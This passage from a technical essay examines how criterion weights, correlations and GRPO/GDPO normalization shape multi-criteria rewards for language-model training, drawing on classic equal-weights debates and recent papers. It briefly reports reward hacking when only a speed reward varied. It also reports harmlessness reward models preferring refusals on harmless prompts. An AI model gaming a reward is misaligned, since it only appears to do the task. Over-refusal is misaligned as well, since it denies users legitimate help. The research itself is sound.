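It also gives a quick check on hand-set rewards. The seven weights in the sodium bicarbonate rubric from *Rubrics as Rewards* look fairly different, but their $v^2$ is only 0.09. Even if the seven items were uncorrelated and varied equally across responses, the weighted total would correlate at 0.96 with a plain count of the items satisfied. An average correlation of 0.2 between items would raise this to 0.98. Choosing a weight of 0.7 rather than 0.9 for a rubric item therefore probably has little effect on the scores.

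### When the criteria fall into groups

Rozeboom's main worry is that an average correlation can hide groups of criteria. For example, a set of eight criteria might have four about correctness and four about style, with correlations of 0.6 within each group and zero between the groups. The average correlation is then 0.26, and the approximate formula gives an agreement of 0.97 between equal weights and weights of 3 on four criteria and 1 on the other four.

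The true figure depends on which criteria have a weight of 3. If the correctness and style groups each have two criteria with a weight of 3 and two with a weight of 1, the agreement is 0.98. If all the correctness criteria have a weight of 3 and all the style criteria a weight of 1, it is 0.89, the same as for two uncorrelated criteria. Eight criteria in two closely correlated groups behave like two criteria when the weights shift between the groups.

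A designer can find the worst case from the principal components of the criteria, the uncorrelated directions along which the scores vary most. When every criterion points the right way, the squared correlation can fall to about

$$\frac{1}{1 + v^2 \lambda_2/\lambda_1},$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the variances along the first and second components. If a single component dominates, the weights hardly matter. In the example the two are equal, so nothing softens the effect of $v^2$. For a long rubric this suggests worrying less about individual items and more about how much weight each broad kind of item gets in total.

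### Wainer's theorem and its correction

Wainer's 1976 paper supports its case for equal weights with an "equal weights theorem". The theorem is about $k$ uncorrelated, standardized predictors whose true weights are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. According to the theorem, the expected loss from giving each predictor a weight of 0.5 is less than $k/96$ of the variance of the outcome, and correlation among the predictors makes the loss considerably smaller.

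The figure is half the correct value. The loss for each predictor is the square of the error in its weight, so the expected loss is the average of $(\beta - 0.5)^2$ over the interval. Wainer integrates this expression and gets 1/96, but leaves out the density of the uniform distribution, which is 2 on an interval of length ½. Including it gives 1/48 per predictor, the variance of that distribution, and a total of $k/48$. He makes the same error in his example with a single predictor, where the weight falls at random between 0.8 and 1.0 and the true value is 0.9. The expected loss there is 0.0033, about five times the 0.00067 he reports. McClelland repeats the error in citing a loss of at most 2.1% for two predictors, which should be 4.2%.

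The remark about correlation doesn't hold either, at least for the loss as Wainer defines it. Writing $\gamma_i$ for the error in weight $i$, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \sum_j \gamma_i \gamma_j \rho_{ij}\Big].$$

If the errors are independent and average zero, as the theorem assumes, every term with $i \neq j$ averages to zero, which leaves $k/48$ whatever the correlations are.

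The range of weights has a more basic problem. Rozeboom proves that Wainer's premises allow no more than three predictors. Uncorrelated predictors explain a share of the variance equal to the sum of their squared weights. For weights between 0.25 and 0.75, the average square is ¼ + 1/48, or about 0.27, so three predictors explain 81% of the variance on average, and four would have to explain 108%. Positive correlations raise the variance explained. With three predictors, a common correlation above 0.125 takes the average past 100%.

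Other researchers soon noticed problems with the theorem. James Laughlin published a comment in 1978 in *Psychological Bulletin*, where the theorem had appeared, and according to Rozeboom the comment corrected it. Robert Pruzek and Frederick also argued that year for other ways to stabilize regression weights. Wainer replied in the same volume, and Laughlin (1979), in *A Bayesian Alternative to Least Squares and Equal Weighting Coefficients in Regression*, notes that the reply "tempered his view". Laughlin's alternative starts by assuming equal weights and revises them using the data, much like the methods in the previous section that pull fitted weights towards equality.

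Pijl and Nijsse (1977) also found the missing factor of two, and give $k/48$ in a footnote to *Een empirisch onderzoek naar de bruikbaarheid van vereenvoudigde gewichten in multipele regressieanalyses*. They tested equal weights on school records, predicting the type of secondary school that pupils reached from two or three predictors at a time, such as test scores, age and the father's occupation. The loss was usually small, but in two of the regressions it exceeded even the corrected figure of about 6% for three predictors. They thought this might be because the true weights in those regressions did not follow Wainer's uniform distribution.

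The useful part of the theorem still holds if we measure the loss as a share of the variance that the best weights would explain. Weights spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.75 have a $v^2$ of 1/12, so by Rozeboom's formula equal weights lose 1/13 of that variance, or about 8%. This is true for any number of uncorrelated predictors, as long as the true weights are all scaled down by the same factor to keep the total explained variance below 100%. Measured this way, the loss also shrinks when the predictors correlate, as Wainer said it would. With ten predictors and a common correlation of 0.3, it falls to under 2%.

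Rozeboom sees little reason to prefer equal weights in general, but thinks that someone who has already scaled a good number of related items as well as possible can safely round the weights to a few simple values. He writes that "second-digit precision in item weighting is generally a waste of effort". A reward designer can rely on this much, but still has to get the rough sizes of the weights right.

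### Wrong weights, missing criteria and wrong signs

Pijl and Nijsse found that rounding their regression weights to two decimals caused almost no loss, but rounding to one decimal often caused losses they considered unacceptable. This happened because weights just under 0.05 became zero, which removed predictors that had contributed a fair amount. The weights applied to raw scores, so an important predictor with a wide scale could have a small weight. Dropping a criterion is the same as setting its weight to zero, so the composite correlation can be used to compare it directly with other weight changes.

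The table compares the true total, in which all criteria have equal weight, with a total that has one mistake in its weights. It shows how closely the two agree.

| Mistake | Three criteria, uncorrelated | Three, correlated at 0.5 | Ten, uncorrelated | Ten, correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight tripled | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| One criterion omitted | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
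| One sign reversed | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

With three uncorrelated criteria, weights of 3:1:1 leave 76% shared variance, omitting one criterion leaves 67%, and reversing a sign leaves 11%. With four uncorrelated criteria, the first two mistakes do equal damage, and with more than four, omitting a criterion does less damage than tripling its weight. Reversing a sign does the most damage in every column.

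The 0.98 in the last column is high because, when ten criteria correlate at 0.5, the nine correct ones outweigh the reversed one. Responses that are better on the reversed criterion still tend to get higher totals. But if two responses differ only on that criterion, the worse one gets the higher reward.

Wainer advises leaving out any predictor whose direction is unknown, and the table supports this. With three uncorrelated criteria, omitting one whose sign is in doubt gives a correlation of 0.82. Including it gives 1 if the assumed sign is right and 0.33 if it is wrong, so including it gives a higher correlation on average only if the designer is at least 72% sure of the sign.

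## Scoring every response versus choosing the best one

The agreement figures so far cover whole sets of options, both good and bad. That suits forecasting, where an error about a weak applicant counts as much as an error about a strong one. McClelland objected in 1978 that decisions are different because they aim to find the single best option, and that the case for equal weights may fail among the few options that could be the best. His objection applies to the second premise of the argument about rewards, that weightings which agree over ordinary responses also agree over the best ones.

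### Only options on the frontier can win

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A dominated option can't come first under any positive weights, because the option that dominates it always has a higher total. The undominated options form the Pareto frontier, where any option that is better than another on one criterion is worse on at least one other. With two criteria, ranking the frontier options by one therefore reverses their ranking by the other.

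This is true even when the criteria correlate positively overall, as test scores and grades do among applicants to graduate school. McClelland points out that no admissions committee hesitates when one applicant has a GRE score of 700 and a grade average of 3.8 and the other has 400 and 2.5. Committees have difficulty with applicants who are strong on one measure and weak on the other.

Suppose seven responses have these scores out of ten for accuracy and clarity: (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 4), (4, 3), (5, 8), (7, 7) and (8, 5). The two criteria correlate at 0.72 over all seven responses, but at −0.93 over the last three, which are the only ones on the frontier. Totals calculated with equal weights and with 3:1 weights in favour of accuracy correlate at 0.98 over the seven responses. Yet the response with the highest total changes from (7, 7) under equal weights to (8, 5) under the 3:1 weights.

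So a composite correlation near 1 doesn't guarantee the same winner. A different winner may still cost very little, though. If 3:1 is correct, the response (8, 5) is worth 29 and (7, 7) is worth 28, so the designer who used equal weights still gets 97% of the attainable value. McClelland proposes this share as the right measure for a decision:

$$u = \frac{\text{true value of the option that the weights in use select}}{\text{true value of the best available option}}.$$

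### The shape of the trade-off

How much value the wrong weights lose depends on how steep the trade-off is. McClelland studies a family of frontiers for two criteria that each run from 0 to 1:

$$x_1^a + x_2^a = 1.$$

With $a = 1$, the frontier is a straight line, and every gain on one criterion means an equal loss on the other. As $a$ increases, the curve bulges towards the ideal point (1, 1) and the trade-off becomes milder. At $a = 8$, one option scores 0.92 on both criteria. McClelland takes 1 and 8 as the practical limits. Below 1, the curve bends inwards and a weighted sum always selects one of its ends. Above 8, one option is so nearly perfect that there is little to decide. The correlation between the criteria along the frontier is −1 for $a = 1$, −0.93 for $a = 2$ and still −0.73 for $a = 8$.

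His main example is $a = 2$, where the frontier is a quarter circle, with true weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The best option is (0.95, 0.32), which has a value of 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.32, or 0.79. Equal weights select (0.71, 0.71), which has a value of 0.71, about 89% of the best. A designer who swaps the weights selects (0.32, 0.95), which has a value of 0.47, or 60% of the best.

On a quarter circle, the selected option always lies in the same direction as the weights. The share of value kept is therefore the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the weights in use, which equals the correlation the two composites would have if the criteria were uncorrelated. With true weights of 3:1 and equal weights in use, it is 0.89. Among the frontier options, the correlation between the composites is only 0.35, because the two criteria largely cancel in an equally weighted total. This low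 correlation makes equal weights look much worse for choosing the best option than they are.

The next table extends the example to a steeper and a milder trade-off. The true weights are 0.75 and 0.25 throughout, and each entry is the share of the attainable value that the designer keeps.

| Weights in use | a = 1.1 | a = 2 | a = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | over 99% | 96% | over 99% |
| Equal | 71% | 89% | 98% |
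| 0.25 and 0.75 (reversed) | 33% | 60% | 92% |
| 1 and 0 | 100% | 95% | 80% |

When $a$ is 1.1, the frontier is almost straight, and the selected option jumps from near one end to near the other as the weights cross equality. Equal weights then select a compromise that scores poorly under almost any unequal weights. Even if the true weights are 0.6 and 0.4, equal weights keep only 88.7% of the achievable value. When $a$ is 8, equal weights keep at least 91.7%, whatever the true weights are.

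Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 understate the difference between the criteria but put them in the right order, and they lose at most 4% of the value on any of the three frontiers. For a true weight of 0.25 and $a = 2$, any estimate from 0.1 to 0.4 keeps at least 95% of the value. McClelland concludes that getting the order right is usually enough. He suggests ranking the criteria and using the ranks as weights, so that with five criteria the most important gets 5 and the least important gets 1. But ignoring the lesser criterion altogether loses a fifth of the value when the trade-off is mild.

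These percentages also depend on the baseline. Under the true weights in the example, a point picked at random along the quarter circle is worth 0.64 on average. The correct weights raise that to 0.79 and equal weights to 0.71, so equal weights provide less than half the improvement that the correct weights do.

Equal weights can lose more value when there are more criteria. If one of four criteria should get half the total weight and the others should share the rest equally, equal weights keep 87% of the value on the four-dimensional version of the $a = 2$ frontier. With eight criteria, one of which should still get half the weight, they keep 66%.

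### Choosing a car

The Automobile Club of Southern California once scored 24 cars on 11 attributes to find the best one for ordinary drivers. Its weights ranged from 20 for fuel economy down to 3 for a small turning circle. Some attributes conflicted. Cars with good fuel economy, for example, tended to be noisier, slower to accelerate and less safe in a crash. Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, redid the Club's selection with other weights.

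The Volvo 164E ranks first under the Club's weights, with 68 points out of a possible 88. Equal weights put the BMW 530i first, although it has only 59 points on the Club's scale, 13% fewer than the Volvo. The two rankings still put about 88% of all pairs of cars in the same order, which corresponds to a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.77.

The 13% understates the loss in one way. A car picked at random from the 24 would average about 54 points, so choosing by the Club's weights gains 14 points over a random pick, while choosing by equal weights gains only 5. But on the equally weighted scale, the BMW beat the Volvo, the Club's favourite, by only 87 to 86, so a shortlist of the top two would have included the Volvo.

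Rank weights also choose the Volvo, which McClelland cites in their favour. In Newman's breakdown by price, however, they choose the AMC Matador (53 points on the Club's scale) over the Datsun 610 (58 points) among cars under $5,000, while equal weights get that group right. In the middle group, both schemes choose a car that ties for first place. Above $6,000, equal weights miss by choosing the BMW again. Each scheme therefore misses once, and three groups are too few to show that rank weights are better.

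### The Denver bullet

In 1974, the Denver police wanted to replace their standard round-nosed bullet with a hollow-point one, which they expected to be better at stopping an attacker from firing back. Civil liberties and minority groups objected that it would cause far worse injuries. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on those criteria. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones.

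Dawes presents this as a success for equal weights. The winning bullet had more stopping power than the standard one, and was less likely to cause serious injury than either the standard bullet or the one the police had recommended. The city council accepted it, and the police adopted it.

McClelland revisits the ratings of 80 bullets on stopping effectiveness and low risk of death. Dawes notes in a footnote that only eight of them were on the Pareto frontier. A weighted sum can't select all eight, because a bullet in a dent in the frontier always scores lower than at least one of the bullets on either side of it. According to McClelland, only three bullets can get the highest score, and the weight on stopping effectiveness determines which one does.

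| Weight on stopping effectiveness | Stopping score of the winner | Low-injury score of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.33 to 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Above 0.54 | 1 | 0 |

Equal weights choose the compromise bullet. If the true weight on stopping effectiveness is 0.7, that bullet is worth 0.45 and the most powerful one 0.70, so equal weights keep only 65% of the value. Using a weight of 0.6 when the true weight is 0.4 keeps 64%. Rank weights, here 0.67 and 0.33, keep at least 88% if the order is right.

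Dawes and McClelland compare the winning bullet with different alternatives. Dawes compares it with the standard bullet, which it beat on both criteria. It would therefore score higher than the standard bullet under any positive weights, so the disagreement about weights was harmless for this comparison. McClelland compares the winner with the other two bullets that could have won, and the choice among those three depends entirely on the weights. If the weight on stopping effectiveness had been 0.55 instead of 0.50, the most dangerous of the three would have won.

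The number of criteria could have mattered as much as the weights. Dawes describes three: stopping effectiveness, serious injury and harm to bystanders. The experts' ratings on the last two were almost perfectly related. With equal weights, stopping effectiveness would get one third of the total, which on McClelland's figures is exactly the boundary between choosing the compromise bullet and choosing the least harmful one.

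Dawes also defends correlation as a measure for choices. He argues that a graduate school has many places to fill, so it needs a good ranking of the applicants, and correlation reflects ranks well. This is reasonable for a school that admits dozens of students, but not for a city that must choose one type of bullet. Reinforcement learning is closer to the school's case at first, because every sampled response that scores above the group's average becomes more probable. It comes to resemble the city's single choice only as training moves the policy towards the frontier.

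### How the criteria for language models correlate

Published correlations between the criteria used to judge language models' responses mostly cover ordinary responses. In *HelpSteer* (2023) and its successor *HelpSteer2* (2024), human annotators rated responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. The table shows how each of the four correlates with helpfulness.

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
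|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

With a correlation of 0.94, helpfulness and correctness are nearly interchangeable. Tripling the weight on one of them produces a composite that still correlates above 0.99 with the equally weighted total. The correlations also depend on which models write the responses. Coherence was a weaker predictor of helpfulness in the second dataset than in the first. Its developers attribute this to stronger models, whose responses were almost all coherent.

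*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analyses 12,000 judgments in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored responses on five criteria. It reports how strongly each criterion depends on three underlying factors (its loadings). Multiplying these loadings together gives the approximate correlations between the criteria.

| | Correctness | Completeness | Style | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.85 | | | |
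| Style | 0.81 | 0.90 | | |
| Safety | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 | |
| Conciseness | −0.03 | −0.28 | −0.29 | −0.03 |

Scores for correctness, completeness and style correlate strongly with one another, while safety and conciseness are each less correlated with the rest. If a designer starts with equal weights on all five criteria and triples the weight on correctness, the composite correlation formula gives a correlation of 0.98 between the new totals and the original ones. Tripling the weight on safety instead lowers the correlation to 0.92, and tripling the weight on conciseness lowers it to 0.86. The choice of weight therefore matters most for safety and conciseness, which developers often add as penalties.

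Both sets of figures pool many prompts. Easier prompts raise the scores on several criteria at once, which makes the scores correlate. An algorithm such as GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, which removes this source of correlation, so the correlations that matter in training may well be lower.

### When a judge gives every criterion the same score

Scores may be highly correlated because good responses really are good in several ways, or because the judge's overall impression influences every score, which psychologists call a halo effect. A halo effect would make the weights unimportant for a bad reason. If a judge's scores for correctness and style both mainly reflect its general impression of the response, raising the weight on correctness doesn't make correctness count for more.

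Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found signs of this in four judge models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B. The judges compared answers on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions, using the same five criteria as the GPT-4o analysis. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation between scores was above 0.93. The judges' scores also predicted their overall verdicts poorly. A statistical model fitted to the five scores left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it didn't reason first.

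A correlation of 0.93 alone can't separate halo from real quality. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to separate them by having 12 judge models score 2,377 student essays. The study measured how strongly each judge's scores on different criteria still correlated after controlling for essay quality. The judges did show halo. A first comparison suggested they had at least as much as trained human raters, but a second, which used the same scoring scheme for both, found no credible excess. Sunkavalli regards the question as open.

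*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) is more favourable to the judges. The two models it tests separate four criteria for summaries about as sharply as human experts do, and far more sharply than crowd workers. However, the models and the experts group different criteria together.

A designer can reduce halo by asking for each criterion in a separate call, which halved it in Sunkavalli's test. Feuer and colleagues found that separate scoring changed the scores dramatically but left the ranking of the models the same. The weights should matter more after a switch to separate calls, because the scores then carry more distinct information.

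### Responses that trade one merit for another

Correlations over ordinary responses don't show what happens when two good responses have different strengths. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judge models compare 50,013 pairs of responses, overall and on 87 separate attributes. Excluding two judges that were strongly influenced by the order of the responses, judges that preferred different responses still agreed 85.9% of the time on which response had more of a given attribute.

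In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two answers about a home workout. All 19 found one answer more specific, and all 18 whose view didn't depend on the order of the answers found the other more insightful. The judges saw much the same trade-off but resolved it differently. Weights estimated from each judge's choices correlated between judges at only about 0.6 on average.

They then kept each judge's attribute judgments and fitted new weights to match the preferred responses in each dataset. On held-out pairs, agreement with those preferences rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Weights explain only part of the disagreements, though. When judges chose different winners, they agreed only 66% of the time on which final answer was more correct, so they often disagreed about the responses themselves too.

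Some trade-offs come from the way developers define the criteria. One set of experiments in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) measures helpfulness by word count, up to a cap of 150 words, and also rewards conciseness, so the two criteria conflict. If the conciseness score fell linearly over the same 150 words, the frontier would have $a = 1$, and the best length would be either 150 words or zero, depending on which criterion had the larger weight.

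Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more directly. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on human preferences about helpfulness, harmlessness or both. On an ordinary helpfulness test, AlpacaEval Easy, the helpfulness models scored the better response higher 87.4% of the time and the harmlessness models only 17.8%. Guessing would give 50%, so the harmlessness models had learned to score the less helpful response higher. On harmless questions that look dangerous, the harmlessness models scored an answer above a refusal in under 6% of cases.

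The direction of the conflict varies between tests. On tests where one response looks helpful but doesn't follow the instruction, the harmlessness models did much better, scoring 74% against 23% on one of them. The sign of the correlation between the two criteria therefore depends on the kind of prompt, and an average over all prompts can hide strong conflict on some of them.

Tanwar and Atanasova also report that the models trained on both kinds of preference kept only 57% to 62% of what at least one of the specialized models got right. This is weaker evidence of conflict, because when two specialized models give opposite answers, one of them is nearly always right, so the figure is close to the combined model's plain accuracy. On AlpacaEval Easy, the combined models scored 88.4%, slightly better than the helpfulness models.

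The shape of the frontier also matters, but there is less evidence about it than about the sign of the correlation. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) measures the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness for Qwen3 and Gemma3 models at five settings of the weights. At high weights on harmlessness, its method scores slightly lower than rival methods on harmlessness and higher on helpfulness by a much larger margin. This compares training methods rather than points on a single frontier, but it suggests that the trade-off is mild near the harmless end and that, as in the $a = 8$ column above, putting nearly all the weight on one criterion sacrifices more than weighting the two equally.

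## The weight that is written and the weight that is applied

Most of the calculations so far used standardized scores, so a weight of 2 counted twice as much as a weight of 1. Developers often sum raw scores instead. A criterion's effective weight, its actual influence on the training signal, then depends on how much the scores vary, how the algorithm normalizes them, how the criteria correlate and how confident the judge is.

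### Scores that hardly vary

Suppose a reward gives one point for a correct answer and one point for the right format. The policy answers correctly half the time and gets the format right 98% of the time, and the two are unrelated. A pass-or-fail score with pass rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for correctness and 0.0196 for format. Correctness therefore contributes about 13 times as much as format to the variance of the total reward.

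A criterion that is uncorrelated with the others and has standard deviation $\sigma_k$ contributes $w_k^2\sigma_k^2$ to the variance of the total reward, so its effective weight is $w_k\sigma_k$. Here the effective weights are 0.5 for correctness and 0.14 for format, a ratio of 3.6:1 even though the written weights are equal. Without format, the reward would still correlate at 0.96 with the original. If the two criteria had equal standard deviations, the correlation would be only 0.71.

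Training compares a group of responses to the same prompt, which widens the gap between the written and applied weights. If every response in the group gets the same score on a criterion, subtracting the group's mean leaves zero, and the criterion contributes nothing at any weight. With a 98% pass rate on format, every response gets the same format score in 92% of groups of four and 72% of groups of 16.

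In other groups, format is the only criterion that varies. Suppose all four answers to an easy question are correct and one has the wrong format. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, which comes entirely from format in this case. With the sample standard deviation (dividing by three rather than four), which the examples below also use, the badly formatted answer gets an advantage of −1.5 and the others get 0.5, whether the weight on format is 1 or 0.01. The weight cancels out, just as it does when a designer multiplies all the weights by the same number.

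The ratio of the two weights therefore affects GRPO's advantages only in groups where both criteria vary. In this example, both vary in about 7% of groups of four.

When every answer in a group is wrong, only the secondary criteria distinguish the responses, which can cause problems. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model that can write several pieces of text at once, and rewarded it for accuracy and speed. When every response in a group was wrong, speed alone determined which ones training favoured, and they report that this often led to reward hacking. They now discard such groups.

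### Normalizing the total or each reward

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it also obscures how many criteria a response satisfied. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two pass-or-fail rewards and two responses per prompt. Whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2, GRPO gives the better response an advantage of 0.71 and the worse one −0.71, so earning both rewards instead of one does not increase the better response's advantage.

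Their alternative, GDPO, standardizes each reward within the group, multiplies it by its weight and adds the results. It then standardizes the sums over the whole batch of prompts, which keeps the size of the updates stable. Before that last step, totals of 0 and 2 now give advantages of −1.41 and 1.41, while totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and 0.71.

Liu and colleagues add that GDPO can give a signal where GRPO gives none. In their example, two responses pass only the first test and a third passes only the second, so every total is 1. But with equal weights GDPO also gives zero here, because each response's two standardized scores are equal and opposite, so they cancel.

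In their tests on tool calling, where a model writes requests for other programs to carry out, a small model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it formatted its output correctly 81% of the time with GDPO and 76% with GRPO. But Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, found that GRPO matched or slightly beat GDPO on new tool-calling problems with two or four rewards, though GDPO did better with three.

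Normalizing each reward changes what a written weight means. *MO-GRPO* (2025), which proposes a similar method, proves that $K$ uncorrelated rewards with equal weights then each have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, or 0.71 for two rewards. In the raw sum of correctness and format above, the correlations are 0.96 and 0.27. The proof uses each reward's true mean and standard deviation, and a small group gives poor estimates of both.

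Olaleye and colleagues show that, if we treat the standard deviations as fixed, GDPO maximizes a sum in which each reward has the weight

$$\frac{w_k}{\sigma_k(x)},$$

where $\sigma_k(x)$ is the reward's standard deviation among the responses to prompt $x$. A reward that varies only slightly on a prompt therefore gets a large weight there. One of their rewards, for length, ranged only from 0.61 to about 0.76 among responses with at least partly correct answers. In groups of such responses, GDPO stretches these small differences to the same size as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. They suspect that this makes the model learn from noise.

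Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation. The size of the weights then matters as well as their ratio, because larger weights produce larger updates. When Liu and colleagues removed the division from GRPO, the model learned to call tools about as accurately as before, but its rate of correct formatting averaged 0% over five runs. They attribute this to unstable training. Another possible reason is that the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. When only the format reward varies, ordinary GRPO magnifies the difference, but without the division the difference stays small.

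*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports the opposite result for noisy scores from a reward model, where removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of the responses. If several responses are about equally good, most of the variation in their scores is noise, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies it.

### Changing the weight on length

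Liu and colleagues also tested whether written weights control what a model learns. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on 40,000 competition maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model writes). They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and varied the weight on length from 1 down to 0.25. In a second set of runs, a response earned the length reward only if its answer was also correct.

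The table gives the percentage of responses over the limit, averaged over five maths benchmarks. Before training it was 54.2%.

| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, correct answers only | GDPO, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 10.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 14.6 | 12.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 17.1 | 12.3 |
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 13.8 |

With the plain length reward, cutting the weight to a quarter barely weakened the model's adherence to the length limit, and average accuracy changed by no more than about one percentage point. Liu and colleagues explain that length is much easier to learn than correctness, so the model maximizes the length reward almost regardless of its weight. Both methods reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while correctness temporarily fell.

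This makes sense, because any positive weight favours the shorter of two equally correct responses. The size of the weight matters only when shortening a response makes it less likely to be correct. Under GRPO, the size cancels out whenever the answers in a group are all right or all wrong.

Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer had a larger effect than any of the weight changes. On AIME, a difficult competition exam, the share of GDPO responses over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3% with a length weight of 1, and accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%. A short wrong answer now earns nothing, so a group of wrong answers no longer pushes the model towards brevity. The condition also shifts some of the length weight to correctness, because turning a short wrong answer into a short correct one now earns both rewards.

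Liu and colleagues conclude that weights work more predictably with this condition. The pattern is clearest for GRPO, where more responses exceed the limit after each cut in the weight. For GDPO, most of the change comes from the cut to 0.75, and the three lower weights give similar results.

### Rewards that are rarely active

Even if an algorithm standardizes each reward, some rewards vary in more groups than others. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, measure a reward's total signal by adding up its squared advantages over a batch. Under GDPO, before the final step over the batch, every group in which the reward varies contributes the same amount and every other group contributes zero. The total is therefore proportional to the share of groups in which the reward varies. For a pass-or-fail reward with pass rate $p$ and groups of $G$ responses, that share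 is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

The next table applies this formula to the example with pass rates of 50% for correctness and 98% for format, assuming these rates are the same for every prompt.

| Responses per group | Groups where correctness varies | Groups where format varies | Ratio of total signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88% | 8% | 11 to 1 |
| 8 | 99% | 15% | 7 to 1 |
| 16 | over 99% | 28% | 3.6 to 1 |
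| 32 | over 99% | 48% | 2.1 to 1 |

In groups of four, GDPO barely improves on the 13:1 ratio of the raw scores. A designer can change the balance considerably by using larger groups, without changing any weights. Zheng and colleagues tested this on tool calling by varying the group size from 4 to 32 while keeping 2,048 responses per step. Every method they compared learned the format sooner with larger groups.

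They then trained three models on maths with the same two kinds of reward as above. At step 40, the length reward had 31–46% as much signal as the correctness reward under GDPO's normalization. This ratio fell below 4% as nearly all responses came within the length limit.

Their method, DARA, multiplies each reward by the square root of $\pi_{\max}/\pi_k$, where $\pi_k$ is the share of groups in which that reward varies and $\pi_{\max}$ is the largest such share. They cap this factor at 5. One version amplifies only positive advantages, and another amplifies negative ones too.

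On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, both versions and GDPO got 80% of responses within the limit by step 20. The two versions reached 99% at steps 66 and 59, compared with step 111 for GDPO. On DeepSeek-R1-7B, they took 56 and 50 steps, compared with 142 for GDPO.

A fixed weight of 5 on length also produced short responses on the smallest model, but accuracy was 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points lower than with DARA's changing weights. It isn't obvious that a nearly satisfied criterion should get more weight. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) does the opposite and reduces a reward's weight as the reward nears its maximum.

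### Correlated rewards and the meaning of a weight

When two rewards correlate, part of what they measure is the same, and a sum counts that part twice. Olaleye and colleagues separate the overlap by replacing the standardized rewards $\hat A$ with uncorrelated components $z$. There is one component for each reward, and the components stay as close as possible to the original rewards. If $\Sigma$ is the table of correlations and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ is the symmetric matrix that gives $\Sigma$ when multiplied by itself, then

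$$w^\top \hat A = (\Sigma^{1/2} w)^\top z.$$

Adding the rewards with weights $w$ therefore applies weights $\Sigma^{1/2}w$ to the components. In one of their tool-calling settings, accuracy had a weight of 1 and format a weight of 0.5, and the two rewards had an average correlation of 0.645. The weights applied to the components are then 1.11 and 0.81, so a written ratio of 2:1 becomes an applied ratio of about 1.4:1.

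This changes the totals less than one might expect. The angle between the written weights and the weights on the components was 9.6 degrees with two rewards, 16.0 with three and 20.7 with four. Because the components are uncorrelated, the correlations between the two sets of totals are the cosines of these angles, which are 0.99, 0.96 and 0.94.

Whether correlation between rewards needs correcting depends on what the designer meant by the weights. Olaleye and colleagues distinguish three meanings. A weight can state how much one reward counts relative to another, so that a point for format is worth half a point for accuracy. Correlation then needs no correction. A weight can also apply to the uncorrelated components of the rewards. They adopt this meaning because a weight of 0.3 on length shouldn't grow just because length rises with accuracy. Finally, a weight can set how closely the total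 moves with each reward (their covariance).

These meanings require very different weights. If we ignore differences in scale, the weight on the format score in their example would be 0.5 under the first meaning, 0.17 under the second and −0.25 under the third.

Their method, WAS-PO, follows the second meaning by "whitening" the rewards: it multiplies them by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ before adding them. With two rewards whose written weights are $a > b > 0$ and whose correlation is $\rho$, the weight on the lighter reward becomes

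$$\frac{a+b}{2\sqrt{1+\rho}} - \frac{a-b}{2\sqrt{1-\rho}}.$$

As $\rho$ approaches 1, the second term grows without limit. The weight turns negative when

$$\rho > \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2},$$

and the algorithm then trains the policy to do worse on a criterion that the designer wanted to reward. For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. Equal weights never cause a reversal.

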